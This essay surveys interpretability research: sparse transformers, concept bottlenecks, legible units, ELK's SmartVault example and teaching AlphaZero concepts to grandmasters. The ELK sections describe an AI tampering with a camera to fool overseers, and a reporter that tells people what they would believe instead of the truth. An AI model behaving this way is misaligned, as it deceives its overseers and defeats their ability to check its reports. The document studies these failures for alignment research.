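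In the best example of people using such descriptions, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it began to answer. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The discovery was real, but the researchers chose which case to report. None of these studies gave people a labelled network and measured how well they could use it to answer new questions.

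Even an accurate description of this kind covers only one activation for one input. It could help a reader judge a particular photograph, but each activation takes around 500 tokens to describe, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. The description also doesn't explain how the network's parts combine or what algorithm they carry out. A reader needs that explanation to judge Prior(z), because the label "wolf-like face" on unit 1 looked false only to someone who followed the wiring down to the pixels.

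## Networks trained to be readable

Developers can make a network's wiring easier to follow, and false labels easier to catch, by restricting the network's form before training. The hypothesis z is still a network that backpropagation can search for, but the restriction rules out many of the tangled arrangements an ordinary network would use. The restricted network is less accurate, needs more compute or has to be larger, and how readable it is depends heavily on the test.

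### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. They restricted the number of connections by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. The share of nonzero weights shrank gradually, usually over the first half of training, and reached about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

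Limiting the number of nonzero weights discourages superposition, because a unit with only a few connections can't easily take part in many features at once. It also makes a snow detector's strong connection harder to hide by splitting it into 50 weak ones, since these would use up 50 of the limited number of nonzero weights and be the first removed.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task alone. A pruning algorithm learned which units to keep and froze the rest at their average values. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right choice. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about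 equally well overall.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. Part of the gap is due to hardware. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything else, and scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks. Gao and colleagues don't expect these networks ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

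### Quotation marks and brackets

One of the tasks is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes, each a single unit or channel, and nine connections:

1. An early layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive at any opening quotation mark. The second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head, which copies information between tokens, uses the first number to find the opening mark.
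3. The head copies the second number to the end of the string. The model predicts a double mark if the number is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so we would expect the model to close a long nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

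This is good evidence that they understood the circuit, because they used it to predict a failure on inputs unlike those they had studied. People would need to make the same kind of prediction about D′.

### Whether the circuits are real

Freezing most of a network can also produce a circuit that the full network never used. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third only some of them did. Drori then tested a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

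A further test closely resembles the husky example. A sentence like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him". In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun either from the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun 81% of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and it often kept only a circuit that failed on same-gender sentences, so anyone reading that small, clear circuit would have learned the wrong rule.

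Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. The experiments also replaced deleted nodes with zeros instead of averages, which may have made the circuits less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the problem by testing single weights across ordinary text. They removed one weight, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions describing those places. One function, for example, picks out the words "import" and "from". For a description to pass, restoring the weight only where the function applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions reliably passed on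 ten new samples of text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Some may have a role that these functions can't express, since most of the functions look at only one token. Even a reliable description covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes. No person judged the descriptions. Using a different language model to write them changed pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the models' ranking stayed the same.

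### Predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck restricts what a prediction can depend on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Koh and colleagues in 2020. The network first estimates a list of named concepts, then computes the answer as a weighted sum of those estimates. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answers, and rewards accuracy on both. For dogs, the list might include "pointed ears" and "thick coat" but not "snow", so snow seems unable to affect the answer.

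The network can still pass on information about a concept missing from the list through the exact values of the other concepts, which researchers call leakage. Suppose D contains equal numbers of huskies on snow and malamutes on grass, and no concept on the list separates the two breeds. The network could give "pointed ears" a value of 0.97 when there is snow and 0.93 when there isn't. A reader would take both as a yes. But if the last layer multiplies the value by 100 and subtracts 95, it gets 2 or −2, which is enough to give the right breed a probability of 88%. Training favours this leak because it lowers the loss by 0.57 nats per photograph compared with guessing, while the slightly worse estimate of the ears adds only 0.02 nats on average.

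Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak, but the model could then tell the breeds apart only if someone added a concept that separates them. Rounding could also destroy information that belongs to the concept. Gao and colleagues restricted each node in their circuits to two values, and the circuits often still worked. Some nodes needed more than two values, such as one with separate values for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

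No list of concepts covers everything a language model has to know, so later designs add a channel for the rest. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, a company that builds such models and has a commercial interest in their success. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights and a library of more than 33,000 concepts, which an automatic system used to label over a trillion tokens of text. Just before the output, the model represents its internal vector as a sum:

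h = k + u + ε

Here k contains the known concepts, u contains concepts the model discovered in training, and ε is the remainder. The last layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of their contributions.

The concept module adds only 4% to the model's weights. On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the benchmark scores of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This approach has far less overhead than setting most weights to zero, but it also makes much less of the network readable, because the module comes after an otherwise ordinary transformer. A reader can see that "husky" contributed to a prediction, but not why the network detected a husky, because that happens in the earlier layers, which are not readable. Those layers could contain the snow rule even if there were no leakage.

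### Units with a fixed operation

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) restricts what each unit can compute. A unit starts from two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, each measuring how strongly some feature is present. Half of the units output A × B, which is high only if both features are present. The others output A × (1 − B), which is high if the first is present and the second is absent. The paper similarly restricts the values that attention heads copy. Training still determines which features A and B measure, and each unit's later effects are unrestricted.

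A value near 0.5 is hard to read as a yes or a no, so Oskin added a penalty of v(1 − v) for each value v. It is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5. But instead of sharpening the units, a strong enough penalty made most of them useless. Suppose a unit outputs 0.4 for pictures with snow and 0.3 for all others. Both numbers are below 0.5, so the penalty pushes both towards 0, and the unit stops responding to snow. The average penalty for a unit with mean μ shows why training has no reason to avoid this:

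average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance.

A detector that outputs 1 for half the pictures and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its average penalty is zero. A unit that always outputs 0 also has a penalty of zero, and training reached that state more easily.

To fix this, Oskin added a second penalty on any value whose variance falls below 0.003. A detector that is active on one token in a hundred has a variance of 0.0099, so the new penalty does not affect rare features like this one. A further version let each unit blend its fixed operation with an ordinary one, for a small penalty, and no unit switched entirely to the ordinary operation. In the table, a value counts as readable if it is usually within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. Perplexity measures errors on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and lower is better.

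| Training | Readable values in units | Readable values in attention | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First penalty only | 2% | 20% | 240 |
| With the variance penalty | 25% | 45% | 144 |
| With blended units | 78% | 50% | 143 |

Oskin reports that the repaired models performed about as well as an ordinary transformer of the same size, but they had only 125 million weights, and each result comes from a single training run. Training became unstable when more than about half of a layer consisted purely of the fixed operations. In a companion paper, *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), the first penalty alone kept the units active, but units stopped firing when Oskin added a penalty on high values. The right amount of penalty evidently depends on the details of the model.

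These percentages are also a generous measure of readability, because the variance penalty trains units to pass part of the same test. A value can be close to 0 or 1 and vary with the input without corresponding to anything a person could name. Oskin checked this separately by looking at which words each unit makes more likely. Only 38.7% of the units in the blended model promoted a recognisable category of words, or 65.3% after correcting for how each layer represents words. Simple features such as line breaks usually had their own unit, but a feature that detected clause and sentence boundaries was spread over 21 units.

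The restriction shortened explanations of some predictions. After "The cat is much bigger", about 1,200 parts of an ordinary transformer contributed to the prediction "than", compared with about 31 in Oskin's model. Another penalty, which discouraged units from being active together, reduced this to about 15, including units that respond to "longer" and "more". It also made concepts easier to edit, since changing one took a single unit instead of a typical group of 562. But the share of readable values in units fell from 78% to 62%, and some predictions, such as the word after "They will never", still involved hundreds of parts.

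### Whether the trade-off improves with scale

Gao and colleagues found that making a sparse network wider, with the same number of nonzero weights, improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. One reason is that the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information, and a wider network has more positions to choose from. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying the positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight. Reducing the number of nonzero weights at a fixed width made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse.

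Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of compute. They report that as compute increased, the models detected concepts more accurately and kept known and discovered concepts more separate. More of each prediction also passed through concepts, and the concepts matched their human labels better. The company's post *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes the gains in detection and separation mainly to larger models and the better match with labels mainly to more data.

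Madsen and colleagues conclude that the penalty for using the module doesn't grow with scale. They describe it as a small, fixed shift in the exponents for the best use of a given amount of compute. But the effect of such a shift compounds as compute grows, so the penalty is not quite fixed. For example, a shift of 0.01 in the exponent for model size would change the best size by about 7% for every thousandfold increase in compute.

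Guide Labs designed both the models and the measures, and the results may have a less impressive explanation. The library had the same 33,000 concepts at every model size. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03 in a space of 1,000 dimensions and by about half as much in 4,000, so a larger model can separate a fixed list of concepts more easily. It will also learn more that isn't on the list. Discovered concepts can absorb some of this, but they don't have human names. A useful independent test would check whether the values of named concepts can be used to predict things they shouldn't, such as snow from the value of "pointed ears".

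There is also evidence against a general improvement. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more data improved a sparse model's predictions but generally made its circuits larger. The team used the same 20 tasks as the networks grew, so the results don't cover the harder tasks that a larger network can do. Oskin tested only one model size, but in that model abstract concepts were spread over more units in the deeper layers.

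### From one circuit to a whole network

A small circuit explains one behaviour, whereas Prior(z) is a judgement of everything in z. The quotation-mark circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others don't. The bracket circuit uses six channels with 283 connections, and related parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their explanation add another 1,217. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to interpret. In a comment on Leo Gao's 2025 announcement of the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

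A ten-word description of each weight in a network with 10 million nonzero weights would add up to 100 million words, or more than three years of reading. Such a network is far less capable than the models people most want to oversee, and by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's figures, about 85% of its weights would have no reliable description.

Gao and colleagues suggest reading only part of a large model's behaviour. They trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with small networks called bridges to translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse network and translated the change, the dense network became much more likely to predict the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. They propose applying the method to a narrow subject such as deception. Developers would keep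 the dense network's performance, but people could judge only the behaviour that the sparse network covers, and only as far as the translation is accurate.

A completely readable network can still be wrong. Limiting connections is another way of preferring simple rules, so it may favour the snow rule. None of these designs includes a human judgement of whether the rules are believable. In imitative generalisation, the human prior would have to supply that judgement. A sparse network would at least make it easier to find and reject a strong connection from snow to "husky".

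## Whether people could use the best hypothesis

A reader can reject a strong connection from snow to "husky" because both are familiar. All the candidates for z depend on people recognising much of what a model has learned, and on some readable z predicting nearly as well as the best unreadable one. Such a z may not exist, or it may be too hard to find. Even if a search finds one, people may not be able to use it to answer their questions.

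*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, asks whether imitative generalisation would be enough if its technical difficulties could be overcome.

### The SmartVault

Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with a camera, many other sensors, and machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. A trained network, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

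Footage of a diamond on its pedestal doesn't prove that the diamond is there, because some sequences of actions might replace it with a fake or feed the camera a false picture. If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage that follows, its calculations must somehow account for the tampering. The owners would like to ask whether the diamond is still in the room and get an answer based on those calculations.

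One could train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's activations, using situations simple enough for people to know the answers. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A human simulator follows the rule that worried Christiano and Barnes most. It predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage, so it reports that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would fool people.

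Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail, even an unlikely one. In their main test case, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, such as the voltage on a wire or the location of a diamond, with probabilities that describe how each depends on others.

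### Learning by science and by gradient descent

One remedy, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", is to improve people's understanding until they know everything the predictor knows. AI assistants could help people think of hypotheses and run experiments, and people would revise their own Bayes net through changes they understand. Better-informed people could label subtler cases of tampering correctly, and a reporter that imitated less informed people would then make mistakes in training.

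Their objection is that gradient descent may acquire the same knowledge with much less computation, because it makes any change to the weights that improves the predictions, whether or not anyone could explain it. Their example is a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which could take far less computation to train than a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. In the SmartVault, the AI might discover that an innocent-looking pattern of memory use makes transistors corrupt nearby data, and use this to alter the camera's picture. Human scientists with the same computing budget might not have discovered the physics involved.

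This argument is about how much work it would take to find a readable account of the transistors. Such an account could still exist, and people could still use it if they had it. The only evidence is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might still show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

They then propose imitative generalisation to combine the two. People would adopt whichever change to their Bayes net lets them predict the footage best, with a penalty for changes they find improbable. Gradient descent would find this change, which plays the role of z. This answers the objection only if gradient descent can search through readable hypotheses. If a language model instead searches by studying failures and rewriting a text or a program, the process is closer to science, and the difference in efficiency may return.

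### Finding the diamond in an unfamiliar model

Christiano and colleagues hope z would add knowledge about things like transistors without changing people's concepts of diamonds and robbers. But the search rewards accurate predictions of the footage, and the net that predicts it best may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted that net could predict the footage and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room. This is an ontology mismatch, where a model describes the world using different things from the ones people ask about. It would be worse if the net used the familiar names for different things, as with false but consistent labels on a network's units.

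Some mismatches are easy to deal with. If the predictor has a variable for the contents of every point in space, a short program can check each point and report where the diamond is.

Christiano and colleagues also give a more detailed example, based on the Game of Life. Its world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step. Suppose people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They have learned to recognise several kinds of object from these counts, including the glider, a group of five live cells that drifts diagonally. The predictor has instead learned the rules, and it makes its predictions by modelling individual cells.

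People could read these rules in a minute and might find them very plausible, but the rules don't mention gliders. To find a glider among the cells, someone has to know that it can appear as any of 16 small patterns. A list of those patterns would be a short dictionary between the two ways of describing the world. For an object made of 10,000 cells, the dictionary would have to specify all 10,000, while people's own description of how the object moves might be hardly any longer than their description of how a glider moves. Training with a bias towards simple reporters could then favour the human simulator, because the simulator needs only people's own description.

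The rules of the Game of Life are therefore readable in only one sense, because people can judge how plausible they are but can't use them to answer questions about gliders. The failure here comes after the search, which has found an excellent z.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect real mismatches to be as tidy as one between objects and cells. They worry more about models whose concepts are neither more detailed nor more general versions of human ones, and which may have no short explanation. This is the closest they come to arguing that no readable z exists, and they present it only as a possibility. With unlimited time, people could work through a network's arithmetic by hand, so whether a readable z exists depends on how much time and help the reader is allowed.

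### Recognising the right translation

People might still learn to use an unfamiliar model. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program and a way to watch its output as a video. Working out the program's rules through science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the program running, we might need only a few years to find ourselves in it, and the right correspondence might be obvious once we saw it. But Christiano and colleagues could not describe how people would recognise the correct correspondence in every model.

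One possible test is to look for strange patterns across many cases. Suppose that, when the AI uses memory in a certain way, there is a 49% chance that it tampers with the camera and a 1% chance that it stops the robber. People can see how it uses memory but don't know that this matters. The footage will show a safe diamond about half the time. A direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%. A human simulator assigns equal probability to the two explanations, so it reports each in about 25% of cases but both together in only 0.5%, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. People might wonder why a seemingly harmless use of memory makes both events so common but almost never together. A more sophisticated reporter could avoid suspicion by making its false answers consistent across cases.

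The Alignment Research Center later held a competition for better methods. *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes, and gives counterexamples to the main families of ideas. One counterexample is a predictor that keeps a list of claims in an internal language. Where it stores a fact about the diamond might depend on which other facts it detected first. Labels that give each unit one fixed meaning, as in Barnes's annotated network, would not help with such a predictor.

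### Correct answers from people with z

Even people who shared all of a model's concepts could not be sure of training it to be honest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that the AI and the people use the same variables. They consider an evaluator who is always right during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. They prove that if training selects only for optimal performance, it may then produce a model that gives the answers the evaluator would approve instead of its own best guesses. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every optimal model will reproduce them.

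The final model in imitative generalisation is meant to imitate a human evaluator who has z. This is safe as long as people with z answer correctly. If they regularly mistook some other variable for the diamond, the model would learn the same mistake, because it is trained to imitate them. The theorem about perfect feedback doesn't rule out choosing a good z, because the human prior can distinguish hypotheses that make the same predictions. But it does show that the method depends heavily on people applying z correctly.

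People can have information without being able to use it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator raw data from a laser scanner. The operator sees the same measurements as the drone but can't interpret them, while the drone can use them to work out the shapes of nearby objects. A person given z could be in the operator's position.

### Models that do their own searching

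Training might also produce a learned optimiser, a network that itself searches for plans or trains further models. The SmartVault's predictor could use an internal model of the world to choose calculations that should lead to accurate predictions. Such a predictor might detect that a question could never have appeared in training, and answer it quite differently.

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalisation to find a predictor's inner model without its optimiser, the part that searches. The inner model should be simpler than the whole predictor, which has to contain both. If people helped by amplification could use the inner model as well as the predictor does, a search for the best z would naturally find it. Developers would then train a system to imitate people using that knowledge, and would not need to deploy the optimiser.

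The appendix also covers a predictor that trains a small model while it runs, perhaps to simulate certain objects faster. The reporter might then train its own small reporter to say what people would believe, which would repeat the original problem one level down. Christiano and colleagues hope that people could use z to find where this inner learning happens. People could then extract the small model's knowledge with whatever method had worked on the predictor, and use it to answer questions for the final training.

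Both suggestions are preliminary and need a solution to ontology mismatch. Christiano became interested in ontology mismatch through his work on learned optimisers. He had considered ways to learn what a dangerous agent knows without reproducing the agent, and realised that people who had the agent's model might still be unable to tell whether its plans were dangerous. The three researchers didn't know whether matching a model's concepts to human ones made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

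### Teaching grandmasters

Counterexamples can't show how often real knowledge is beyond people's reach. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post about an experiment with chess players, mentions an argument by Collin Burns that such methods offer an average-case approach to the problem. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They taught four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, ideas from a program that had learned chess by playing against itself.

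Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a vector in AlphaZero's activations. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines it had considered, and looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v · a⁺ₜ ≥ v · a⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here a⁺ₜ and a⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a weaker one. The concept is therefore more strongly present along the line AlphaZero chose. Keeping the sum small makes most of the vector's entries zero. They also searched for the opposite pattern, where AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

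They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which seldom chose the same moves, could learn each concept from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also discarded 27.1% of the rest because those concepts didn't fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. Many candidates may have been familiar ideas or have applied to a single position, so 97.6% is not the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people can't learn. But the selection favoured knowledge that examples can convey.

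Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
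| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because this mix of gains, ties and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

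The experiment also had no control group that studied unrelated positions, and each concept had only one student. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Still, the study, which they describe as a proof of concept, makes it likely that people can learn some knowledge found only in a superhuman system. Examples seem to have worked better here than written explanations in the LENS study, though the tasks and participants were very different.

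One puzzle shows why a human prior could get in the way of such knowledge. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Without that weakness, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, a grandmaster described a move as "not natural". In imitative generalisation, a low prior would count against correct ideas like these, and the data would have to outweigh it.

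### What chess players already share with the machine

AlphaZero's ideas concern pieces and squares that grandmasters already know. The grandmasters could copy a good move without knowing which vector it came from, and they didn't have to work out which parts of an unfamiliar model represented the chessboard. In the SmartVault, people first have to work out which parts of the model represent the diamond.

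Some evidence suggests that a shared world leads to shared concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, even though it was trained without human games. This makes a complete mismatch between human concepts and the network's less likely, at least in chess. But researchers can check the match in chess because they can work out from the board whether most of these concepts are present. Nobody can check in the same way whether a diamond is still there when the camera has been tampered with, and in that case a match with what people would believe might look just as good as a match with the truth.

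People without special expertise can also learn from machines. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people played a game in which each of ten moves won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach moves worth 400 points. The players formed 30 groups of five generations, and each generation after the first could learn from the previous one. In half the groups, the first generation included three machine players, which practised on 1,000 games in the time people needed for six.

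Only one of the 600 people in the groups without machines discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In the groups with machines, people in the next generation always learned it, and in nine of the 15 groups it survived in every later generation. Between about 30% and 50% of the people in those later generations also described it in writing, which shows that many had understood the idea as well as copied the moves.

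The strategy can be stated in one sentence, and people could see from the machines' higher scores whom to copy. In the first generation that could learn from others, 90% chose a machine. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a discovery spreads among people only if they can learn it and easily recognise its advantage. They cite AlphaFold as a case where this hasn't happened, because its success has not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. This could be because people can't apply the knowledge involved, or because a readable account exists and nobody has found it.

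Go offers a more encouraging example from outside the laboratory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a study by Shin and colleagues in which human players improved after AlphaGo, an earlier program from the same line of research, introduced new strategies. It also cites work by Ma and colleagues on models that explain their moves in English. Such explanations could speed up teaching, but a convincing explanation may not be the real reason for a move.

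In all these games, a bad idea eventually shows in the score. A person who misunderstands AlphaZero's concept will choose worse moves, but a person who misidentifies the diamond in z may still predict every camera image correctly. In a fairer test, the researchers would know the answer but the participants would not. For example, people could learn to recognise objects in the Game of Life from the counts alone, then receive the rules and the state of every cell. The researchers could then ask them where the gliders were in cases where the counts were misleading.
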